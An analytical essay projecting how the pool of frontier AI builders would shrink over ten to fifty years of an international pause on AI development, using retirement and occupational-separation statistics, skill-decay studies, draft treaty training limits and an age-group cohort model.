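It is reasonable to assume that, among living frontier builders of either sex, 97 percent would not have retired by age 42, 92 percent by 52 and 74 percent by 62. Plausible guesses for the later ages, where the published rates are least useful, are 20 percent at 72 and 5 percent at 82. The ages of current software developers don't establish when builders would retire, because software employed far fewer people when today's older workers were choosing careers. Fewer than 2 percent of developers were 65 or over in 2024, compared with 7 percent of all American workers.

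Some retired builders could also return to work. A government that wanted to restart frontier AI development after a thirty-year pause would probably find many of its best candidates among people who had recently retired.

### Whether rich builders would stop sooner

Ordinary retirement patterns may not fit people who can afford to stop working at 35. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI earn more than $10 million a year. If tax took half of one year's pay, the remaining $5 million could provide about $150,000 a year at a 3 percent withdrawal rate. Others hold company shares worth far more than their salaries.

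Studies generally find that lottery winners and heirs work somewhat less after getting the money, but most don't stop working. Some frontier builders could have retired years ago and haven't, presumably because they enjoy the work or think it matters.

A pause would remove that reason for staying. A lottery winner can keep the same job, but a builder who was already rich would have to retire or take a different job, perhaps a duller and worse-paid one. The lottery evidence could therefore understate how many would stop working.

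A pause could destroy much of the wealth that would let AI builders retire early. Investors value AI companies partly for the more capable models they expect them to build, so a ban on those models would probably cut share prices sharply. An engineer who sold shares before the pause could still retire early, while a colleague who kept the same number might need another job. Recent recruits, who make up much of the workforce, have had the least time to earn or sell shares.

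Senior people would probably be the most likely to retire on their wealth. If a tenth of a pool of 5,000 retired within five years of the halt, the remaining 4,500 would still be 90 times the middle estimate of the minimum team. But if that tenth were the wealthiest and included half of the 150 or so people whom David Luan would trust to run a whole project, a restart would lose much more than a tenth of its leadership. The retirees would still be fairly young, and some might return out of duty or curiosity, but a government could not count on a high salary to bring them back.

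## How many would change careers, and how much skill they would keep

People in their thirties rarely die or retire, but they change occupation fairly often. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' model of retirements also covers changes of occupation. In its example, a male health worker aged 30 to 34 has a 3.2 percent chance of changing occupation each year and a 0.3 percent chance of leaving the labour force. By his late fifties the two chances are about equal, and in his early sixties he is nearly four times as likely to leave the labour force as to change occupation. According to the bureau's *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*, older workers usually have more experience, pay and responsibility in their current occupation, and some of that would be worth little elsewhere.

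People who work with computers change occupation more often than health workers. In the Bureau's breakdown by occupation, a woman aged 55 to 59 has a 1.4 percent chance of changing occupation each year if she is a health worker with a bachelor's degree, 2.6 percent if she has a computer or mathematical job and the same degree, and 4.1 percent if she has such a job and a doctorate. The same differences in the model's scores apply to a younger man, so a man in his early thirties with a computer job has about a 5 percent chance of changing occupation each year if he has a bachelor's degree, and about 8 percent if he has a doctorate.

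The table applies these rates to a man who is 32 when the pause begins, and the rates fall as he ages. As before, the survival figures assume death rates half as high as the official ones. Each column excludes the other causes of loss.

| Years into the pause | Age | Alive | Not retired | Never changed occupation (bachelor's) | Never changed occupation (doctorate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 99% | 97% | 63% | 49% |
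| 20 | 52 | 97% | 92% | 44% | 28% |
| 30 | 62 | 92% | 74% | 33% | 18% |

After ten years, death and retirement together would have removed about 4 percent of such men, while between 37 and 51 percent would have changed occupation at least once. These figures are uncertain because they extrapolate far from one example worker, the Bureau warns that small samples can distort its estimates for unusual groups, and anyone who left and came back is counted as having left. But even large errors would not close the gap between career changes and losses from death and retirement.

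### Two official rates of leaving

The Bureau has published two very different leaving rates for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole. *Occupational separations* (Wolf and Lockard, 2018) gives them as 1.5 percent a year in the projections for 2014–24 and 6.5 percent a year in those for 2016–26. The rate rose because the Bureau changed its method, not because workers began leaving more often. Over thirty years, a cohort with no new entrants would keep 64 percent of its members at the lower rate and 13 percent at the higher one.

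The old method divided the workers in an occupation into 13 age groups and compared each group's size with its size five years later, when its members were five years older. If a group had shrunk, the Bureau counted the difference as people leaving. The method never followed individuals. Wolf and Lockard use an imaginary occupation with only two age groups to explain the problem.

| Age group | People entering | People leaving | Leavers the old method counts |
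|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Old | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Total | 125 | 125 | 75 |

The old method finds only 75 of the 125 people who leave. It misses all 25 young leavers because more young people join than leave. It also misses 25 of the old leavers because 25 other people of the same age replace them.

The number of people the occupation has permanently lost depends on how many of those 25 older entrants are former members coming back. If all of them are, the loss is 100. If only 10 are, it is 115. The old method underestimates the loss in both cases.

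The new method follows individuals and counts those who move to another of the 22 major occupational groups, as well as those who leave the labour force. The Bureau treats these departures as permanent, although some people will eventually return.

The old rate is wrong for a pause because the old method cancels out an engineer who quits at 35 with a newcomer who joins at 35, and a closed cohort has no newcomers. The old rates were also hard to believe. Averaged over all occupations, they implied that a typical worker stays in the same occupation for about 42 years, whereas the new rates imply a little over nine. The 6.5 percent rate is much closer to the right one for a projection, though it includes retirements from a workforce that is older than the frontier builders.

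A more recent rate takes some arithmetic. Job openings come either from growth or from people leaving, so

$$\text{leaving rate} = \frac{\text{openings per year} - \text{new jobs per year}}{\text{average employment}}$$

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* puts computer and mathematical employment at 5,416,700 in 2024 and 5,962,300 in 2034, which means about 54,600 new jobs a year. The Bureau also expects 317,700 openings a year in computer occupations, a figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Technology Occupations*, and another 37,700 in mathematical occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025). The result is

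$$\frac{355{,}400 - 54{,}600}{5{,}689{,}500} \approx 5.3\%$$

The same calculation gives about 5.4 percent for computer and information research scientists, using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. For software developers and testers, it gives about 4.4 percent, using the newer 2025–35 projections in the bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

All these rates assume that the next ten years will resemble the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are unlikely to work well if technology advances much faster than in the past. AI already writes a great deal of code, so the 4.4 percent for developers could easily be too low.

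### What the official rates miss

The most serious weakness of the official rates for this purpose is that they count people who move to other software work as staying, and many frontier builders would make that move. If an engineer stopped training models and spent thirty years writing payroll software for a bank, the Bureau would count her as staying the whole time, because she would still be in a computer occupation.

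Promotion causes the opposite error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a researcher who becomes a computer and information systems manager as having left, because that job is in the management group. Yet the Bureau lists this move as a normal step up for both software developers and research scientists. On a frontier project, the promoted person may be the one most worth keeping. David Luan was running a laboratory and had a manager's job title when he estimated how many people could lead a frontier project, and he would presumably count himself among them.

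The Bureau uses such broad groups partly because finer ones would contain many errors. Wolf and Lockard cite a comparison of survey answers with employers' records in which the two disagreed about a worker's detailed occupation 42 percent of the time and about the major group 19 percent of the time. With so many errors, a survey of detailed occupations would record many career changes that never happened.

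Private data also conflict. The Indeed Hiring Lab found that 69 percent of people who moved directly to a new job between 2022 and 2024 also moved to a different category of occupation. But according to Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes*, more than 63 percent of those who switched jobs in 2023 came from the same type of role. The two firms sort jobs differently, and the choice of categories is enough to determine whether a typical job switcher counts as a career changer. Neither firm's figures nor the Bureau's include a category for people who train frontier models.

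### How long scientists keep publishing

Studies of scientists come closer to following named people for decades. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) tracked more than 100,000 authors in the main journals of astronomy, ecology and robotics, and counted scientists as gone when their names stopped appearing. Half of those who entered in the 1960s were gone after 35 years, compared with five years for those who entered in the 2010s. Assuming a constant rate within each group, attrition rose from about 2 percent a year to about 13 percent.

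Much of the change came from junior researchers who stayed only briefly. The share of scientists who never led a paper rose from 25 to 60 percent. Many of them were probably doctoral students or assistants on short contracts who worked for a large team for a few years and then found a job elsewhere.

Kwiek and Szymula (2024) covered more fields in *Quantifying attrition in science*. They followed 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010, in 38 mostly rich countries, until 2022. About a third of the 2000 group had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. That means roughly 8 percent of those still publishing stopped each year in the first five years, and a little under 6 percent in the next five.

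These results suggest that recent recruits would leave the field fastest. But the results exaggerate the loss of skill, especially in AI, because they count scientists who stop publishing as having left science. Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so some of the world's most experienced frontier AI builders would be counted as having left years ago. A scientist who moved from a university to OpenAI might stop publishing just as she began to learn the work.

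### How a sudden halt would differ

People normally leave a laboratory one by one, mostly by choice, and somebody else takes over their work. On the first day of a pause, every frontier training job would end, but the builders would still have all their skills.

Past recessions offer a little evidence about what people do when jobs disappear. Wolf and Lockard report that 4.2 percent of workers in all occupations changed occupation over a nine-month period in 2008–10, compared with 4.4 percent in other years. Losing a job evidently doesn't push most people into a new line of work. However, a recession makes jobs scarce nearly everywhere, so people have few other jobs to move into, whereas a pause would eliminate one kind of job and leave most others unaffected.

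Frontier builders would have plenty of other computing work, at least at first. The 2025–35 projections imply 106,100 openings a year for software developers and testers in the United States. If all 5,000 builders in the middle estimate took such jobs, they would fill less than 5 percent of one year's openings. Some could also keep existing models running, if the rules of the pause allowed it. Their choices would narrow if AI tools reduced the demand for programmers, and people who came from physics or finance might return to those fields.

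A rough assumption is that a quarter of builders would leave computing in the first two years, and 5 percent of the rest would leave each year after that. Ignoring deaths and retirements, half would still be in computing after ten years, 30 percent after twenty and 18 percent after thirty. The share remaining after ten years would be 70 percent if a tenth left in the first two years and 3 percent of the rest left each year after that, or 26 percent if those rates were half and 8 percent.

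A former builder who has left computing might still return for a restart. The Bureau assumes that people who move to a different major group are unlikely to return, which is sensible in ordinary times because somebody else has their old job and the new one may well be better. After a long pause, though, a government would be looking for people with experience that almost nobody else had. It could pay them very well and might need them for only a year or two.

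Former builders would still get harder to recall with time. A builder of 35 can move across the country for an interesting job more easily than one of 55 with a senior post, a house and elderly parents. Governments could make their return more likely by keeping a register of former builders and paying them a small retainer, as armies do with reservists, but anyone who wanted to break the rules could also use the register to find recruits.

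No study has measured how many people would return to a banned occupation after decades away. Suppose that 80 percent of those still in computing would come back if asked, along with half of those who had left it. With the middle assumption about career change, 65 percent of living, unretired builders would return after ten years and 55 percent after thirty. The share falls slowly because half of those who change careers would still come back. If only one in ten of them would, the thirty-year figure would drop to 22 percent. The willingness of former builders to return therefore matters more than how many of them still work in computing, and it is also the number we know least about.

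### How much people forget

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles in *Factors that influence skill decay and retention*. The studies had trained people in some skill, left them without practice for a while and then tested them again. To compare different tests, the researchers expressed each loss as an effect size,

$$d = \frac{\text{average score later} - \text{average score after training}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

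where the standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. People lost very little within a day. After more than a year without practice, $d$ was about −1.4. On a bell curve, this means that the average person had sunk to a level that about 92 percent of people had beaten just after training.

An effect size gives the drop in the average score as a number of standard deviations, not as a share of the skill people had. If trainees scored 80 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a $d$ of −1.4 would bring the average down to 73. They would still know most of what they had learned. With a standard deviation of 20, the same $d$ would bring the average down to 52.

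People also lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on artificial tasks than on natural ones. Building frontier AI is mental work, which suggests greater loss, but it is also a natural task, which suggests less. Most participants in such studies had learned a narrow task over a short period. A builder who has spent six years on training runs has had far more practice, which generally slows forgetting.

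The psychologist Harry Bahrick studied much longer gaps in *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984). He tested 733 people on Spanish, some of whom had last studied it at school or college 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used the language since studying it. He compared people with different gaps, because he could not follow the same people for half a century, and adjusted for how much Spanish they had originally learned.

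Scores fell quickly for the first three to six years and then stayed almost level for up to thirty years. They then fell again, possibly because the people tested were by then quite old. Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted "permastore", and people who had taken more courses and earned better grades had more of it.

A later study by Bahrick and Hall (1991), *Lifetime maintenance of high school mathematics content*, is more useful for frontier builders. It tested adults on school algebra up to half a century after they had taken it. People who had gone on to study calculus or more advanced mathematics at college had lost very little, even if they had not practised since. Those who had done equally well in the school course but taken no mathematics at college scored nearly at the level of guessing. Good marks at school did very little to slow the loss. Using algebra for several more years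 while learning something harder seems to have protected it.

If the same holds for model training, veterans would keep much of their knowledge, while recent recruits could lose most of theirs. Recruits are the larger group because the laboratories have grown fast. A pool of 5,000 builders might include only several hundred with enough experience to retain much of what they know.

These studies are harder to apply to research judgement. Someone answering an algebra question knows that it is about algebra and has a right answer, whereas an engineer watching a training run must first notice that something is wrong. Hugging Face's engineers recognised a noisy loss curve because it reminded them of an old bug. People usually do better in memory tests at recognising something than at recalling it unprompted, which suggests that a former builder might spot a familiar fault long after forgetting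 how to fix it. But nobody has tested AI researchers after a decade or more away.

Former builders would also relearn faster than beginners learn. They could look up a forgotten command for restarting a run in a minute, but deciding whether to use it while thousands of chips sit idle may take longer to relearn. For a rough projection, it seems reasonable to assume that a builder with at least five years' experience would keep about two thirds of her useful judgement after ten years without practice, and nearly as much after thirty. For someone who had worked on only one run, a quarter is a more cautious figure. These fractions are guesses based on the shape of Bahrick's curves, and they describe people on their first day back.

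### Skills that go out of date

Besides forgetting, people can lose usable skill through *obsolescence*, which happens when the work changes. An engineer with a perfect memory would still struggle if the chips, software and methods she remembered were no longer in use.

In technical careers, obsolescence is often the bigger problem. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) used online job adverts to measure how fast the skills employers ask for changed between 2007 and 2019. It found that graduates in subjects such as computer science start with a large pay advantage that shrinks quickly, and that many move to slower-changing occupations as they gain experience. The paper attributes this to new skills replacing the ones these graduates learned. Frontier AI has changed faster than most technical fields. A researcher who left in 2020, soon after OpenAI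 built GPT-3, would have missed most of what laboratories now do with reinforcement learning.

A pause would greatly slow the rate at which builders' skills become outdated. If nobody trains a more capable model for twenty years, the best training methods of 2026 will still be the best known in 2046, and a returning builder will not have fallen behind rivals who obeyed the rules. An experienced builder might therefore lose less of her value in twenty years of a strict pause than in five years away from a field advancing at full speed.

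The hardware and software around the models would still change, however, because computers would need replacing and games, weather forecasting and banking would still push chipmakers and programmers to change their products. By 2046 a builder might find that the software she used to split a model across thousands of chips no longer ran on anything she could buy. Her knowledge of its error messages would then be worthless, but it would probably still be useful to test an idea on a small model first, or to suspect the code that splits a model when the model's scores look slightly too low.

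How fast her skills went out of date would also depend on the pause's rules. If people could publish new ideas about training but not try them at full scale, the theory could advance for decades while her practical experience still dated from 2026. When she came back, she would have to judge which parts of a large body of work to trust, when none of it had been tested on a frontier model.

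## What a pause would let people practise and teach

The rules of a pause decide whether anyone new can learn to build frontier models. If nobody can, today's builders are a closed cohort and their number can only fall. If a few people still join each year, the pool shrinks only until departures match arrivals. With $E$ newcomers a year and a constant attrition rate $a$,

$$N_{t+1} = (1-a)N_t + E$$

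and the number settles at $E/a$. At an attrition rate of 5 percent, ten newcomers a year would eventually sustain 200 people, which is the high estimate of the minimum team. So a pause could close nearly every job in the field and still leave enough people for a restart, as long as those few newcomers got real practice.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would be "of unlimited duration", with a review conference every three years. Students choosing a career could not count on frontier AI development to restart during their working lives, so few would probably prepare for it.

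### Training under the limits

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and sets these limits:

| Operations in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| Above $10^{23}$, if the run starts from a finished model | Banned |

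These limits leave room for a good deal of practice. A common rule of thumb is that a training run uses six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, had used about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations at 1 trillion tokens, when the engineers noticed the effects of the seed bug. The run would have needed approval, but it could have continued to about 55 trillion tokens before reaching the permitted maximum. Engineers could therefore still encounter such faults and learn from them. They could not legally repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run, which used about three times the maximum number of operations.

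Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s there would reach the banned level of $10^{24}$ in less than 12 days. A team could get used to hardware failures on a run that short, but not to problems that build up over months.

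Many of these runs might never happen. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would have let a team go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days. Companies would also have little reason to train a mid-sized general model while they could legally run much better ones from before the pause.

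Developers would have more reason to train models for particular uses. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and some training runs for these uses could exceed $10^{24}$ operations. An engineer training a driving system would still deal with broken chips and unstable losses, but would get much less practice at choosing trillions of tokens of text.

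The ability to choose experiments would decline more. Any run above $10^{22}$ operations could use only techniques on an official whitelist, and inspectors would check the code. The team could make small changes that the agency had approved in advance, but would have to report them. An engineer could probably still decide how far to rewind a failing run, but she could not try a new way of updating the weights.

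### Running existing models

Companies could keep running their existing models. Their staff would still make those models run quickly and replace failed machines, and they would have to move the models to new hardware repeatedly because AI chips last only a few years. They could also fine-tune a model for a hospital or a law firm, within the limit of $10^{23}$ operations.

But inspectors could slow the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow connections could serve users but not train a large model. Its engineers would then lose practice at splitting a training run across thousands of chips, the part of training where the SmolLM3 bug occurred. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient chips and into algorithms that make models more capable while they run, and much of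 the permitted work would be maintenance.

### What universities could teach

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on scattered training sites and better AI chips. Officials would classify this research as either *Controlled Research*, which could continue under monitoring, or *Banned Research*, which would have to stop. Work on a single application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

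The ban would cover much more than experiments. Governments "must not assist, encourage, or share Banned Research", and the examples of forbidden help include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. A professor could not supervise a thesis on a cheaper way to train language models, even if the student ran no experiments.

It is less clear whether she could teach the methods of 2026. The draft restricts *improvements* to training methods, which suggests that a lecture on how DeepSeek trained its 2024 model would be legal. Somebody would also have to teach inspectors the techniques on the whitelist. But officials could later change what is restricted, and the agency's head could do so immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers keeping the laboratories' current methods secret,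 and cites the American law that classifies nuclear weapon designs by default. A cautious university might therefore drop the course.

Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level once the research became illegal, and calls the figure speculative. For a pool of 5,000 builders, that would equal the work of 50 to 500 people, about enough for a minimum team. However, much of this work would presumably be secret or take place in countries outside the agreement. The people doing it would stay in practice and might train successors, but a lawful project could not easily hire them.

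Former researchers could face interviews and checks on where they worked, and former AI companies could have foreign auditors in their offices. Scher adds monitoring software on work computers and, in the strictest version, secure offices where staff may not bring their own phones. These measures would not themselves stop anyone from doing permitted work, but they would make the jobs most like building frontier AI the least pleasant, and more builders would probably leave for ordinary software work. The same checks could also produce the list of former builders that a restart would need.

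### A cap on computing alone

Governments could instead limit how much computing power people may use and leave research and teaching alone. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much research could continue under such a limit. He listed 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to work out how many operations and how much hardware the experiments had used. A limit of 8 H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations.

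MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. So doctoral students could keep inventing better training methods and testing them on small models, and their professors could publish the methods. There would be a steady supply of people who knew the theory and had trained small models.

They would not be frontier builders, though. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He found that nine of the 36 innovations required hardly any operations, but such work can still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, was developed on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A cap would therefore make it hardest to practise the skills that large runs depend on. Scher also notes that, according to people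 in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments work poorly at scale. Researchers under a cap would keep producing ideas that work in small experiments without finding out which ones fail at scale.

The greater difficulty is that AI might keep advancing during the pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for ten years, a training run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what takes about $6 \times 10^{28}$ with today's methods. A cap on computing would probably slow this progress because researchers could not test their ideas at scale. But even at a third of the current pace, ten years of research would reduce the computing needed about 39-fold. Research that kept the workforce's skills current would therefore also make the cap less effective over time, which is why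 Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well.

ControlAI, which set out its 20-year plan in *A Narrow Path*, accepts more of this risk. A ControlAI policy brief would let developers apply for a licence to train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. If regulators granted some of the licences, teams could keep recruiting juniors and teaching them on large runs. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would also prohibit automated AI research. The rule is meant to improve safety, but it would also leave more of the work to people.

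Other proposals would be looser still. An example in Keep the Future Human sets the limit at $10^{27}$ operations, more than 300 times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Under a limit that high, the workforce might hardly shrink.

### Whether safety research would keep the skills alive

Of the work a pause would permit, safety research is probably the most like building frontier AI. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for safety evaluations, and they hope the world would put more effort into alignment during the halt. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies provides for voluntary contributions to research on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

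Safety research varies in how much training it involves. Interpretability researchers mostly study finished weights, and could spend their whole careers on models from before the pause. Evaluators often fine-tune a model to find out whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show, so they would stay good at fine-tuning. A researcher who wants to know whether different training data make a model safer has to train several models from scratch and compare them. She would practise nearly everything a frontier builder does, but on a much smaller scale.

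Officials might also stop some of the most useful safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour, came partly from safety researchers, but it also made models much more useful. Barnett mentions it as an example of progress in training methods. Under the draft agreement, officials could reasonably ban the next similar technique, and students would then lose the chance to learn by developing it.

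Safety research alone would therefore probably not keep anyone in practice at frontier scale. Governments could keep people in practice by allowing one large training run every few years, with newcomers working beside veterans. The team could follow a recipe from 2026, so that the finished model would be no more capable than those already in use. Scher and colleagues don't list practice among their exceptions, but they would also allow other activities that the head of the agency considers safe. The obvious objection is that such a team could quickly build something more dangerous if its government abandoned the agreement.

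### Paying builders to do other work

Some people who had built frontier AI would need new jobs, which governments could fund. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American program to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work and kept them in contact with scientists abroad.

The centre shows that governments are willing to pay for such a scheme. It is harder to tell how well the scheme worked, because many of the scientists might never have worked for another country's weapons program even without the money. Scher and colleagues don't assess its results. We also can't tell from a scientist's continued employment whether he could still have designed a weapon after ten years of civilian research.

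Paid work preserves a skill only if people use it on the job. After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers through Project Overcast, which Scher and colleagues cite as another example of controlling experts by paying them well. Those engineers stayed in practice because they kept building rockets. A nuclear physicist who moved to medical imaging would have kept up his mathematics and some of his laboratory skills, but not his skill in weapons work.

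Climate modelling, which is legal under the draft, would be a fairly close match for AI builders' skills. It runs on large computers whose parts fail and whose software has to divide the work among many chips. A builder who moved there would keep much of her skill with hardware but would forget how to choose text for a language model. A medical AI project would preserve more of her skills if it trained its own models.

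Paying 5,000 people $300,000 a year would cost $1.5 billion, which the United States and China could easily afford, so money would probably not be the main obstacle. But the grants would only slow the loss of existing builders. Governments would also have to fund beginners to replace those who left.

### How losing junior work breaks the chain

The economist Enrique Ide has modelled what happens to tacit knowledge when beginners have too little to do. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, divides a career into two stages. Novices do routine tasks for experts, whom they meet at random, and learn by watching them. They also come up with ideas of their own. When a novice becomes an expert, her skill is

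$$\text{skill} = \max(\text{skill of the best expert she met},\ \text{quality of her own idea})$$

Machines can do the routine tasks instead of novices. If the machines are expensive, employers keep hiring novices, and knowledge is fully passed on. If they are cheaper, some novices still learn, but the economy grows more slowly. When machines do nearly all the routine work, novices meet so few experts that skill gradually erodes and growth stops, an outcome Ide calls "Learning Breakdown".

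The damage takes a long time to show. In Ide's rough calculation for the United States, automating 30 percent of entry-level tasks raises output by about 7 percent within a decade but leaves it almost 20 percent lower after a century. Later generations therefore bear the loss from a change that benefits employers immediately. Ide presents this as an illustration, not a forecast. The calculation also describes a whole economy, so its percentages don't carry over to one small occupation.

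A strict pause would cut off the learning faster than automation does in Ide's model, because the experts would stop doing the work too. A newcomer would have only her own ideas, and the ban would prevent her from testing them on a frontier model. Ide assumes that each career stage lasts 20 years, so everyone who was an expert when the pause began would have retired 20 years later, and the most senior people left would be those who were novices in 2026. AI careers move much faster, so many of today's novices would already have learned a lot, but they would have nobody to pass it on to.

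Even a pause that permitted some training runs might not produce many successors to today's researchers. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. If so, a few veterans could carry out a permitted run by having AI models do the tasks that juniors used to do. Ide cites research that found a similar problem in surgery, where junior surgeons' practical skills deteriorated after hospitals adopted robotic systems.

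Existing AI models might also give novices some of the advice they once got from experts. Ide finds that such tools can partly make up for lost training but can also make novices less willing to learn by doing the work. Ide suggests subsidising mentoring and taxing entry-level automation, among other remedies. During a pause, governments would have a more direct option. Their inspectors would already have to approve every sizeable training run, and could refuse unless the team included beginners and gave them real decisions to make.

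## How many builders would remain after ten to fifty years

Of 5,000 frontier builders at the start of a pause, about 3,000 might be able and willing to return after ten years, 1,400 after thirty and 100 after fifty. Nobody seems to have published a projection for this workforce, so these figures come from a simple model that combines the earlier assumptions about deaths, retirement, career changes and willingness to return. The early figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the later ones by more.

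### What a constant rate would give

The quickest projection uses the same attrition rate every year. Wolf and Lockard give two rates for computer and mathematical occupations, 6.5 percent from the new method and 1.5 percent from the old one.

| Years into the pause | Left at 6.5% a year | Left at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 86% |
| 20 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 13% | 64% |
| 40 | 7% | 55% |
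| 50 | 3% | 47% |

The lower departure rate can't be right for a long pause, because it leaves nearly half the builders at work after fifty years, when even those who started in their twenties would be over 70. The higher rate gives a more believable answer, but it still applies equally to 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds.

The actual risk of leaving an occupation falls and then rises with age. For the male health worker in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics example, the chances of changing occupation and of leaving the labour force add up to 3.5 percent a year in his early thirties, 2.5 percent in his late forties and 8.8 percent in his late sixties.

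In an ordinary occupation these differences average out, because young people join as old people leave. Wolf and Lockard state the assumption that the mix of workers in an occupation stays about the same throughout a ten-year projection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' current method still applies its rates to the present mix. The assumption fails for a closed cohort from the first year, because everyone in it gets older and nobody young joins.

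The method the Bureau abandoned handled this better. It moved people into the next age group after five years and then applied that group's rate. Its rates were far too low, but moving people through the age groups is the right way to project a pause.

Real cohorts don't leave at a constant rate either. Kwiek and Szymula followed scientists who first published in 2000. In the third year, 8.0 percent of those still publishing stopped, and in the twelfth year 4.5 percent did. After nineteen years, 32 percent were still publishing, compared with the 26 percent who would have been if the average rate of the first five years had continued. The yearly rate had climbed back to 7.2 percent by then, though some of that rise may not be real, because a scientist who took a long break near the end of the data looks the same as one who quit. The data also end well before most of these scientists reached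 retirement age, so we can't tell from them what happens to a cohort in its sixties.

### Following each age group

The age-based model splits the pool into four groups and gives everyone in a group the same starting age: 27, 34, 44 or 54. The number still working in computing after $t$ years is

$$P(t) = N\,C(t)\sum_i w_i\,S_i(t)\,R_i(t)$$

where

- $N$ is the number of builders when the pause begins;
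- $w_i$ is the share of them in age group $i$ (25, 50, 20 and 5 percent, from youngest to oldest);
- $S_i(t)$ is the share of the group still alive, which comes from multiplying together the chances of surviving each year;
- $R_i(t)$ is the share of the living who have not retired;
- $C(t)$ is the share of the unretired who still work in computing.

Some people who have left computing would come back for a restart, and some who stayed would refuse. With the earlier guesses that 80 percent of the first group below and 50 percent of the second would return, the number of recallable builders is

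$$B(t) = N\Big[\underbrace{0.8\,C(t)}_{\text{in computing}}+\underbrace{0.5\,(1-C(t))}_{\text{left computing}}\Big]\sum_i w_i\,S_i(t)\,R_i(t)$$

The last step accounts for forgetting. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 builders are veterans with at least five years' experience, of whom 250 are in their thirties, 200 are in their forties and 50 are older. Suppose also that each veteran keeps two thirds of their useful judgement and everyone else keeps a quarter. Adding up these fractions gives a *skill-weighted* count, which is roughly the number of fully practised builders who would match the whole group.

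For example, the largest age group contains 2,500 people who are 34 when the pause begins and 64 when it ends thirty years later.

1. **Deaths.** The Social Security Administration table has 96,291 men alive at 34 and 80,314 at 64, a ratio of 0.834. Halving the death rates raises it to 0.913. The figure for women is 0.948. With four men to every woman, 92.0 percent survive, or about 2,300 people.
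2. **Retirement.** The earlier assumptions have 74 percent of people not yet retired at 62 and 20 percent at 72. A straight line between those points gives 63.2 percent at 64. Dividing by the 99.4 percent who had not retired at 34 gives 63.6 percent, so 1,463 people remain.
3. **Career changes.** A quarter leave computing in the first two years and 5 percent of the rest leave each year after that, so $C = 0.75 \times 0.95^{28} = 0.178$. About 261 people are still in computing and 1,202 have left it.
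4. **Willingness.** Eighty percent of the 261 and half of the 1,202 make 810 recallable builders.
5. **Forgetting.** A tenth of the group were veterans, so 81 of the 810 keep two thirds of their judgement and 729 keep a quarter. Together they are worth about 236 builders in full practice.

Repeating this for every group gives the totals.

| Years | Alive | Under 65 | Not retired | Still in computing | Recallable | Skill-weighted |
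|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,900 | 4,800 | 4,700 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 880 |
| 20 | 4,800 | 4,100 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 2,300 | 670 |
| 30 | 4,500 | 2,300 | 2,600 | 460 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 40 | 3,900 | almost none | 910 | 100 | 480 | 130 |
| 50 | 3,000 | none | 190 | 10 | 100 | 26 |

(The under-65 column spreads people evenly across each age band, because a single starting age would make a whole group turn 65 on the same day.)

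The skill-weighted count falls from 5,000 to 880 in the first ten years, even though almost everyone is still alive and of working age, mainly because most of the pool had little experience to begin with. The count then takes another twenty years to halve. It falls steeply again after year 30, as builders who were in their thirties when the pause began reach their late sixties and retire.

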